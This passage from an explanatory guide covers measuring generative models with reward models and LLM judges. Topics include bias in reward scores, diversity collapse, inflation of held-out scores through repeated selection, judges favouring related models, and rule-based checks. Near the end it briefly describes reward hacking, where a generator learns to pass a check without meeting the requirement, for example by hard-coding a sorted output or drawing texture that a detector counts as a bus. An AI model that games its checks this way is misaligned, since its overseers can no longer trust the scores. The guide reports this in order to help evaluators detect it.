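One remedy is to set a separate passing score for each language, but this requires software to identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English sentences, a standard tool labelled 44% of these prompts as English, and the share of answers that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

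### Social tastes

Image reward models can also score pictures of some people higher than pictures of others. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) generated images of men and women doing the same 42 activities, such as baking or fishing. They scored the images against prompts that mentioned only "a person" of a given ethnicity. HPSv2.0 scored images of men higher by 0.60 standard deviations on average. Its successor, HPSv2.1, scored images of women higher by 0.10, and PickScore did so by 0.12.

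The preference data showed similar leanings. In the data behind HPSv2.0, annotators more often chose the image of a man for 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's data, they more often chose the image of a woman for 11 of 18. If true quality is defined as those annotators' judgment, part of this preference isn't an error, and asking them to judge the new images would not reveal a problem. The evaluator has to decide separately whether the measure should include this preference.

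*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested 16 text reward models and found that 12 significantly preferred sentences that fit a gender stereotype, while none preferred the opposite. In a separate test that changed only the pronouns, six models favoured male versions and four favoured female ones. A varied panel of reward models could partly cancel the pronoun bias, but not the stereotype bias, because most of its members would share it.

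A high rank on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not predict less gender bias. An overall bias score can also hide biases that offset each other. Skywork-8B scored close to neutral overall only because its preference for gender and occupational stereotypes offset its preference against racial and religious ones. The size of these effects depends on the wording of the prompt. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence cut Skywork-8B's preference for male pronouns by more than half.

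Some of a reward model's biases come from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used ten reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original language models and in reward models they trained on identical preference data.

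One-word answers are an unusual test, and the difference may matter less for ordinary replies, but it gives evaluators another reason to choose a held-out model with a different base network from the training reward. Instructing the scorer to be fair may not help. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found no evidence that examples or instructions in the prompt could steer reward models away from their social biases. Evaluators can check for bias more directly by changing only the detail that should not matter and comparing the scores. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) does this by adding a mention of race or gender before an otherwise unchanged response.

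### Why a mean score cannot measure diversity

A held-out reward model can score every single output correctly and still miss a loss of diversity. The reason is in the formula for the mean score on one prompt:

$$R(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y).$$

Each output contributes its probability times its score to the mean score, regardless of what else the generator produces. The mean is therefore highest when the generator always produces the top-scoring output.

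Suppose a generator can make five kinds of picture for the prompt "a dog". The scores and shares are invented, and the scores equal true quality.

| Picture | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait at sunset | 6 | 20% | 96% |
| Running on a beach | 5 | 20% | 1% |
| Asleep on a sofa | 5 | 20% | 1% |
| Watercolour of a puppy | 5 | 20% | 1% |
| Black-and-white street photo | 4 | 20% | 1% |
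| **Mean score** | | **5.00** | **5.95** |

The mean score rises by almost a full point, and a better scorer or a larger sample would not change that result. But the chance that two pictures are of the same kind also rises, from 20% to 92%. If each user wants one of the five kinds, with equal numbers wanting each, and asks for four pictures, the chance of getting at least one of the right kind falls from 59% before training to 23% after.

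When Liu and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train a generator on PickScore without a KL penalty, its scores rose, but its images converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. With the penalty, the images stayed diverse.

The KL penalty helps because it makes concentrating on one output costly. If $\pi_0$ is the original generator and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best generator is

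$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the sunset portrait's share in the example rises only to 45%. The mean score is 5.39, and the user finds the right kind of picture 53% of the time. But the penalty preserves only the diversity the original generator had, and it doesn't measure how much is left.

How often a generator shows men or women is also a property of its whole set of outputs. Cai and colleagues tuned a video generator on different image reward models and asked for videos of people without specifying their gender. Before tuning, about 90% of the videos showed men. The share rose to 96% with HPSv2.0 and fell to 61% with HPSv2.1. Each video of a man may be a good response to its prompt, so scoring videos one at a time can't reveal that nearly all of them show men.

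Evaluators who already draw several samples per prompt can use the spread of the scores to spot a possible collapse with little extra work. In the dog example, the standard deviation falls from 0.63 to 0.26. Nearly identical pictures get nearly identical scores, so a collapse reduces the spread. But a small spread doesn't prove a collapse, since very different pictures can be equally good. The smaller spread also narrows the confidence interval, which makes the collapsed generator's score look more reliable. Measuring diversity properly requires comparing the outputs with one another.

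### How a held-out scorer becomes a target

Choosing among saved versions of a generator by their held-out scores is best-of-n over generators, so the winner's score is too high. To see by how much, suppose a developer saves 20 versions, scores them all and keeps the best. The score of version $t$ is

$$H_t = Q_t + e_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $Q_t$ is its true quality, $e_t$ is the scorer's error on that version and $\varepsilon_t$ is sampling noise.

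Let the three terms be independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.10 for quality, 0.10 for the scorer's error and 0.05 for noise. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of 20 is about 1.87 standard deviations above average, or 0.28. The developer can score the chosen version again in several ways:

| How she scores the chosen version | Expected gain over the average version |
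|---|---|
| Same scorer, same samples | 0.28 |
| Same scorer, new prompts and samples | 0.25 |
| New scorer, error correlation of 0.5 with the old one | 0.19 |
| New scorer, independent errors | 0.12 |

The true gain is 0.12, so new samples correct little of the overstatement and a new scorer corrects more. (The example gives both scorers errors of the same size.)

The choice was sensible because it gave the developer a better generator than the average of the 20. Held-out scores are useful for deciding when to stop training or how strong to make the KL penalty. The mistake is to report the score that guided the choice as if it were an independent measurement.

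Choosing repeatedly by the held-out score inflates it more than choosing once among many options. Suppose a team makes ten design decisions with five options each. None of the options affects true quality, but each changes the scorer's error by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. Picking the best-scoring option adds about 0.06 each time, and if these changes add up, the score ends up 0.58 too high. Choosing once among 50 finished versions with the same variation would add only 0.11. A team that checks the held-out score every day can therefore end up with a score far above true quality through decisions that each seem minor.

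The same selection can happen across a field. If 20 teams test methods that make no real difference and only the team with the highest score publishes, the published gain is inflated even though nobody trained on the scorer. Public scorers are especially prone to this because many teams use the same few. Some developers then add them to their training rewards, as happened with the aesthetic score and ImageReward in GARDO. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a related process in which generators and evaluators adapt to each other during training and often preserve their shared weaknesses.

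### A final scorer, used once

The safeguard is to keep a second held-out reward model unused until development is over. The team chooses this model at the start, preferably one trained on different annotators' judgments and built on a different base network from the scorer used during development. Before running it, the team writes down the generator to be tested, the baseline, the new prompts and the number of samples. It then runs the comparison once and reports the result, whatever it is.

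Even a yes-or-no result from the final scorer can influence development. If the scorer shows no gain and the team goes back to improve the generator, the next final test needs a different scorer. When none is available, the team can at least report how many versions it compared and how often it used each scorer, so that readers can judge how much selection may have contributed to the result.

If other researchers chose a project's starting generator or training method for its high scores from a public reward model, that model's errors will already have affected the project's results. The bias can also favour the baseline, which may be well known because it scored highly. A private reward model, fitted to preferences that the team collected and never released, avoids this problem. Like any other scorer, it can still give a high score to an image of a six-fingered hand, and its mean score doesn't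 measure diversity.

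## How can a reward model be tested as an evaluator?

The usual test of a reward model is pair accuracy. Developers take pairs of outputs that people have compared, score both with the model, and count how often the preferred output gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on which pairs it is tested on. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduced the image scorer of the same name, reports the accuracy of eight scorers on several sets of human comparisons. The aesthetic score ordered 76.8% of the pairs correctly in one set and 56.8% in another. The HPSv3 scorer's accuracy ranged from 66.8% to 85.4%.

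Noisy labels also lower measured accuracy. Suppose a scorer agrees with the majority of readers on 90% of pairs, but each test label is a single reader's vote, which matches the majority 80% of the time. If the scorer's mistakes are independent of the voters', its measured accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$. A good scorer can therefore have only modest measured accuracy, though a scorer with high accuracy isn't necessarily a good evaluator.

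### Equal accuracy, unequal bias

Suppose generators A and B each answer 400 prompts. People prefer A's output on 200 prompts and B's on the other 200, so A's true win rate is 50%. Two scorers each order 300 of the 400 pairs correctly:

| Scorer | Wrong where people preferred A | Wrong where people preferred B | Accuracy | Reported win rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 75% | 50% |
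| All errors favour A | 0 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 75% | 75% |

Random errors cancel out. The other scorer gives A 100 wins it didn't deserve on top of the 200 it did, so A appears to have a large lead even though it is no better than the other generator.

In general, let $f_A$ be the share of all pairs that a scorer wrongly awards to A, and $f_B$ the share it wrongly awards to B. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (f_A + f_B), \qquad \text{reported win rate} - \text{true win rate} = f_A - f_B.$$

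When a reward model compares outputs from models A and B, it wrongly prefers A's output in some share of pairs and B's in another. Its accuracy depends on the sum of these two shares, while the bias in A's win rate depends on their difference. An accuracy of 75% therefore guarantees only that the reported win rate is within 25 points of the true one.

Random errors can understate a model's lead without changing which model comes first. If people preferred model A on 60% of prompts, a scorer that was wrong on a random quarter of pairs would score A as the winner on 55%. Errors that all favour one model can reverse the order. If people preferred A on 40% of prompts, a scorer that wrongly awarded it another 25% of prompts would score A as the winner on 65%.

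In practice, a reward model's errors can favor one kind of answer, such as longer ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The reward model Starling-RM-34B matched 62.9% of all votes, but only 39.2% of those for the shorter answer. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was less accurate overall, at 59.3%, but matched 62.7% of the votes for the shorter answer.

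Some drop is normal for a scorer that uses length as evidence, because voters chose the longer answer about 60% of the time. But 39.2% is worse than guessing. If training makes a generator's answers longer, Starling's errors will tend to favour the trained version.

### Ranking outputs and ranking generators

The purpose of an evaluation is usually to compare generators rather than individual answers. The PPE votes cover 20 language models, so Frick and colleagues could also rank the models by each scorer's choices and compare that ranking with the one from human votes. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

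| Scorer | Pair accuracy | Correlation with human ranking of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 0.81 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Rule based only on length | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The Skywork model had the lowest pair accuracy of the 29 scorers and judges compared, but it ranked the generators better than any other reward model did. The length rule was more accurate than Skywork on pairs but much worse at ranking generators, because its mistakes consistently favour wordy ones.

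However, a scorer with low accuracy requires many comparisons. If the Skywork model's errors were purely random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as about 51.3%, and detecting that lead would take roughly 57 times as many comparisons as with error-free labels. The 20 models also ranged from GPT-4o to a 7-billion-parameter open model, which made much of the ranking easy. A tuned generator and its baseline are usually much closer in quality.

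LLM judges show a similar split. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers from nine generators in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests. They measured agreement with individual votes by Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) and agreement between rankings by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a κ of only 0.30 but a τ of 0.89. Claude Opus 5.5 had a κ of 0.20 and a τ of 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna had 0.05 and 0.17. Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8 but found 0.67, so evaluators can't assume that disagreements over single answers will average out in the ranking.

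Some of the errors clearly depended on who had built the generator. Three of the five judges favoured their own provider's systems more than human voters did, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. Collecting more verdicts didn't solve the problem. Of 23 pairs of generators with a clear human preference, Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference on 22 with 25 verdicts each, while Luna failed on 16 even with the largest samples tested. In marketing, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that LLM judges' rankings typically had a correlation of 0.35 or lower with those of human panels, and that changing the judge often reordered the generators.

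### Ordinary outputs and optimised ones

Most test pairs contain ordinary outputs, not ones that training or selection has pushed towards high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary pairs, but whose scores diverged on outputs that one of them had selected.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same language model and randomly flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the gold standard, with the other nine as training rewards, which gave 90 combinations. The measure of success was

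$$\frac{\text{gain in gold score from optimising the training reward}}{\text{gain in gold score from optimising the gold model itself}}.$$

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as optimisation continued, while with another it fell under almost every training reward. These reward models differed mainly in how much random noise their training labels contained. Public reward models also differ in their data and base networks, so accuracy may predict their results even less well.

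Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if errors were normally distributed and independent of quality. They solved the relation numerically, but it has a simple exact form. If $a$ is the accuracy, the expected share of a high score that reflects true quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big).$$

In the best-of-16 example, where half of the score was real, the reward model would be 75% accurate. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the score would be real, and at 65% accuracy, only 21% would be. Some measured results fell far from this curve, so the conversion is only a guide to the effect of regressional Goodhart alone.

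How well accuracy predicted success also depended on the quality of the test outputs. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the test pairs compared a high-ranking response with a middling one, while for best-of-n, comparing middling responses with poor ones worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so the reward model has to judge better outputs correctly. Drawing the test responses from the starting generator didn't consistently improve the prediction, probably because that generator produces few of the outputs that training will favour.

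In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) describes a visual reward model failure that is hidden in exactly the cases that optimisation makes more common. A targeted test can expose such failures, as the pairs of clean and distorted images did in the previous section, but only if the tester knows which failure to look for.

### Which tests predict training results?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real chatbot users. In five domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should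 score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one of the right ones.

Malik and colleagues took most of the benchmark's prompts from people. They labelled most of the answers using program checks, LLM judges, majority voting among generated answers and manual verification, rather than preference votes. The benchmark therefore tests whether a reward model can identify correct and appropriate answers, which is not quite the same as predicting what people like.

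Reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predicted their best-of-n results well. For each prompt in seven standard tests, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its choices was 0.87.

Benchmark scores were much less closely linked to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same generator with PPO. The generator averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, and a comparable DPO version reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced generators about as good as the DPO version. But some of the highest-scoring reward models often did not improve the generator, because they were built on a different model lineage from it. Training the reward models on different prompts from those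 used in PPO also hurt the results.

Malik and colleagues recommend training a generator with a reward model from its own lineage. A developer who does this should choose a held-out reward model from another model family.

Frick and colleagues used human votes to test the link to training. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then used the scores from each of nine reward models to build a separate set of preference pairs. Each pair had the top-scoring answer as the better one and an answer at a random rank as the worse one. They tuned a copy of Llama on each set with DPO and entered the nine copies in Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes on these and a few unmodified models.

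The copy tuned with Athene-RM-70B had the highest rating, at 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. Five of the nine copies scored above the original, and the other four scored two to six points below it, which is within the margin of error.

Pair accuracy on the PPE votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.71 when calculated from the published overall scores. The ranking of 20 generators had no predictive value here, with a correlation of −0.05, and scores on the original RewardBench had a negative correlation. The correlation for pair accuracy rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

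Nine reward models are very few for such conclusions. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.93, and picking the best of many candidate measures tends to inflate that measure's correlation.

These experiments tested reward models as training signals. A measure that doesn't predict training results can still be the right one for choosing an evaluator. The Skywork model, for example, scored 75.8 on RewardBench 2, close to the top score of 77.2, and ranked the 20 generators very well, but the Llama copy tuned with it was no better than the original. In a post announcing the *Preference Proxy Evaluations* benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may suit tasks that rank single responses, such as training, and that rank correlation may suit evaluation. A more direct test of evaluators would be to score the nine tuned copies with reward models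 not used to tune them and compare the resulting ranking with the human votes.

### Image and video scorers

Image and video reward models have mostly been evaluated with the same pair tests. *RewardVerse* (2026), for instance, evaluates video reward models on more than 26,500 pairs and on ratings of single videos. Tests that compare a reward model's ranking of whole generators with a human ranking seem much rarer. *HPSv3* ranks 11 image generators by its own score and describes the result as in line with expectations, which is a weaker check than comparing it with a ranking by human votes.

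*WorldReasonBench* (2026) compared how people and a vision-language judge ranked video generators. The two rankings agreed closely overall, mainly because proprietary generators were well ahead of open ones. They could differ among proprietary generators of similar quality, partly because people declared more ties than the judge did. A developer comparing a tuned generator with its baseline is usually also comparing generators of similar quality, which are harder to rank.

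A reward model with higher pair accuracy doesn't necessarily understand images better. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) found that HPSv3 was substantially worse at visual understanding than the vision-language model it was built from.

Human rankings of similar generators are noisy. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine video reward models on pairs with a controlled difference, such as fewer sampling steps for one of the videos. People agreed with the intended answer on 84% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the kind of difference, and did better than the best reward model on every kind. But when people compared videos from three trained generators, two raters agreed only 59.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

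### Testing a scorer on the generators being compared

The most relevant test uses the trained generator and its baseline. It also takes only a few hundred labelled outputs:

1. Choose 200 new prompts and draw one sample from each generator for every prompt. For 100 of the prompts, draw a second sample from the trained generator, and for the other 100 a second sample from the baseline. This gives 600 outputs.
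2. Ask people to compare the two generators' outputs on all 200 prompts, and the two outputs from the same generator on each set of 100. Hide which generator produced each output, randomise the order, and take the majority of at least three judgements.
3. Score all 600 outputs with the held-out reward model and calculate its accuracy for each kind of pair.
4. For pairs with one output from each generator, compare the scorer's error rate where people preferred the trained output with its error rate where they preferred the baseline.

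All comparisons are between answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that scores pooled across prompts can agree well with the reference only because some prompts get better answers than others, even when the scores rank answers to the same prompt poorly.

Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Pairs | Number | Scorer wrong | Accuracy |
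|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs from the baseline | 100 | 26 | 74% |
| Both outputs from the trained generator | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| One from each, people preferred trained | 110 | 14 | 87% |
| One from each, people preferred baseline | 90 | 36 | 60% |

The scorer is 75% accurate on the 200 pairs with one output from each generator, but its errors favor the trained generator. It is wrong on 40% of the pairs where people preferred the baseline and on only 13% of those where they preferred the trained generator. As a result, it gives the trained generator a win rate of 66%, while people gave it 55%. The 11-point difference has a 95% interval of about 4 to 18 points.

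Comparing error rates matters because raw error counts can mislead. Suppose people preferred the trained generator on 70% of prompts, and a scorer was wrong on a quarter of pairs regardless of which generator people preferred. The scorer would make more mistakes against the trained generator than for it, because people preferred the trained generator in more of the pairs.

The drop from 74% to 60% within the generators suggests that the scorer has more trouble with optimised outputs, although with samples of 100 a drop of this size is barely distinguishable from chance. The trained generator's outputs may also be more alike, which would make them harder for anyone to tell apart. If the annotators also agreed with one another less on those pairs, the drop is only weak evidence of a problem with the scorer.

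Step 2 requires several judgements because random human mistakes pull the human win rate towards 50%. An accurate scorer that shows a larger lead than the human votes do would then wrongly appear to favour the leading generator.

If the two error rates are similar, the scorer is suitable for comparing these generators, even if its accuracy is modest and it needs more prompts. If they differ clearly, the developer can try another scorer or use the human labels to correct the scores. A developer who tries several scorers should keep some labels out of the selection to test the one she picks.

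Two hundred comparisons can't rule out a bias of a few points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 2,400 comparisons for a scorer that is 75% accurate, and the same number of human judgements would measure the win rate directly with equal precision. Such a strict test is worthwhile only if the scorer will then evaluate many similar versions of the generator.

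## What are the alternatives, and what do they cost?

An evaluator can replace the held-out reward model with human comparisons, an LLM judge, rule-based checks, or metrics computed over a whole set of outputs. She can also keep the reward model and correct its scores with a few hundred human labels.

### Human comparison

In a human comparison, people choose the better of two outputs without knowing which generator produced each. If true quality means the judgement of a particular group, votes from that group measure it directly. The main difficulty is collecting enough votes. With $n$ votes on separate prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$. An observed 55% differs significantly from 50% when $1.96 \times 0.5/\sqrt n$ is below 0.05, which requires at least 385 votes.

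An evaluator should plan for more than that. If the true win rate is 55%, the observed one will fall below 55% about half the time, and 385 votes would then miss the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate $p$, she needs

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

| True win rate | Votes needed | Cost at 50 cents a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | $95 |
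| 55% | 780 | $390 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $2,450 |
| 51% | 19,600 | $9,800 |

The 50-cent price is an assumption. Specialists such as doctors or programmers cost far more and may need several minutes for each comparison.

Disagreement among readers can raise the number of votes needed. Suppose the better output is the one most readers prefer, and a single reader agrees with the majority 80% of the time. A true win rate of 55% then appears as $0.55 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times 0.2 = 53\%$, and detecting the lead takes about 2,200 votes instead of 780. Taking the majority of three readers on each prompt raises the expected result to 54%, but it needs about 1,250 prompts and 3,750 votes. If votes are the main expense, it is better to collect one vote per prompt on more prompts.

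If true quality instead means the average share of votes, 53% is the correct answer, because a reader who disagrees with the majority has a different preference and hasn't made a mistake. The evaluator should choose between these definitions before collecting votes.

Raters disagree a lot on some tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared each rater's score with the rounded average of the other raters' scores in six sets of human ratings of essays, dialogues and answers. The two matched exactly 51% to 73% of the time, depending on the set.

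Human evaluations are also hard to extend. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions that relies on expert evaluators, warns that a second group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models becomes harder once the original experts are unavailable. A team that expects to test later versions should save the old outputs so that a new panel can judge old and new together.

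### LLM judges

An evaluator can give an LLM judge written instructions, such as a list of criteria, or a correct answer to compare against, while an ordinary reward model applies whatever preferences it learned in training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two basic formats. In the first, the judge picks the better of two answers, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of generators. In the second, the judge scores one answer at a time. This is simpler, but it may miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys a newer kind of judge that runs explicit checks before giving a verdict.

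These judges have become cheap. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. Rao and Callison-Burch recorded costs for 5,003 verdicts that work out at about 0.04 cents per verdict for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.4 cents for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It cost about 0.001 cents per verdict. The tasks differed from those in 2023, so the fall in price is only approximate.

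### Judges favour models that resemble them

The errors of LLM judges are not independent of the generators they evaluate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong. The questions came from a difficult exam-style benchmark, and the judges didn't see the correct answers. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their actual accuracy and allowed the researchers to measure how similar any two models were:

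$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the rate at which two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. The published version instead uses the probability that each model gives to every option. On questions with four options, two unrelated models that are each 80% accurate would agree about 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42.

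The correlation between the scores a judge gave models and their similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, because accurate models should score high and also tend to resemble an accurate judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and still statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). Excluding the judge's own answers therefore isn't enough to make a ranking fair.

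Shared errors can explain much of this pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a multiple-choice test with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

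Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The model being evaluated gains a point whenever it makes the same mistake as the judge, and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong:

$$\text{judged accuracy} = \text{true accuracy} + P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong}).$$

A judge that is right 80% of the time can make two models look closer in accuracy than they are. In this example, the other numbers are invented. Model A is right on 60% of the questions, gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 9%, and is right on 5% that the judge gets wrong, so its judged accuracy is $60 + 9 - 5 = 64\%$. Model B is right on 90%, gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 5%, and is right on 12% that the judge gets wrong, so its judged accuracy is 83%. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 19. The study found this pattern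 in its data, with judges overstating the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and understating the accuracy of stronger ones.

In an extreme case, the ranking can reverse. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers questions with two options and models that are right wherever the judge is right. With an 80% accurate judge, a model that is 85% accurate disagrees with the judge on 5% of the questions and scores 95%, while a model that is 95% accurate disagrees on 15% and scores 85%. Judging the style of a letter is different from answering exam questions, but an LLM judge can have the same problem whenever a good answer contains information the judge lacks.

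### Different judges with the same errors

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and a second decision model with three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on nine sets of human judgements. They thought the two designs might fail on different items, since LLM judges reason before answering and decision models don't. They took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of seven sets and looked at the LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the second decision model, the figures were 87% observed and 48% expected.

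Some of these "errors" may come from doubtful human labels, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters were on items where the raters disagreed. The sample also contains only the most extreme mistakes. Across all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected by chance, depending on the data set. Pooling the judges' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge.

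Some of the shared error was strictness. In a set of learner essays, human raters gave 36% of the items one of the top two levels, while Jev and the three LLM judges each did so for at most about 4%. Equal strictness toward two generators largely cancels out when they are compared, but it makes a fixed passing score harder to reach.

### When the judge helped to train the generator

Developers often fine-tune a generator on answers written by a stronger model, then use that model or a related one as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how much this inflates the generator's score. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models also judged the students against each other.

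The researchers' leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is with its own teacher as judge than on average across the two teachers. In a symmetrical case, a leakage score of 24% means that each student wins 62% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher judges. For students built on Mistral 7B and taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on the relationship between teacher and judge:

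| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and it also depended on the training method. When the teacher only chose between two answers for DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Despite the low score, a judge that chose those answers is still a training reward under the definition used here, so it doesn't count as held out.

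Style explains part of the leakage. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges identified their own students' answers no better than chance, so asking a judge whether an answer came from its own student would be useless. Telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help. The most effective remedy tested was to adjust the judge's scores using a separate set of data, which reduced the difference between its two error rates (the same quantity as in the four-step test described earlier) from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

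The leakage score compares judges with one another, not with people, so it shows that the origin of the training data matters but not which judge is more accurate. Before choosing a judge, an evaluator should find out which models wrote or labelled those data and avoid judges closely related to them.

### Checks by rule

Some requirements have definite answers that a program can check. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Text recognition can show whether a generated sign has the requested words, and an object detector can count the buses in a picture. Such a check measures one property more reliably than a general preference score does. For example, a reward model may give a high score to a beautiful picture with three buses when the prompt asked for four.

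Rules work best for narrow requests. No simple rule can determine, for example, whether a condolence letter is tactful. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* calls it extremely challenging to write a program that assesses answers to open-ended questions.

Developers can also train a generator to satisfy a rule, but it can get worse in other ways as it does so. The text-rendering reward discussed earlier raised text accuracy while other scores fell, and training on an object detector produced pictures with the right objects in distorted form. A generator can also pass the test without meeting the requirement. If the only test of a sorting function is the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. An image generator could learn to produce a patch of texture that the detector labels as a bus, with no bus in the picture.

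Suppose a generator draws the right objects in a share $b$ of its pictures. The detector passes a share $t$ of the correct pictures and a share $f$ of the incorrect ones, so the reported pass rate is

$$\hat b = t\,b + f\,(1-b).$$

With $b = 0.6$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the reported rate $\hat b$ is 56%. An evaluator who knows $t$ and $f$ can recover the true rate as $(\hat b - f)/(t - f) = 0.51/0.85 = 60\%$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two error rates in its estimates for LLM judges.

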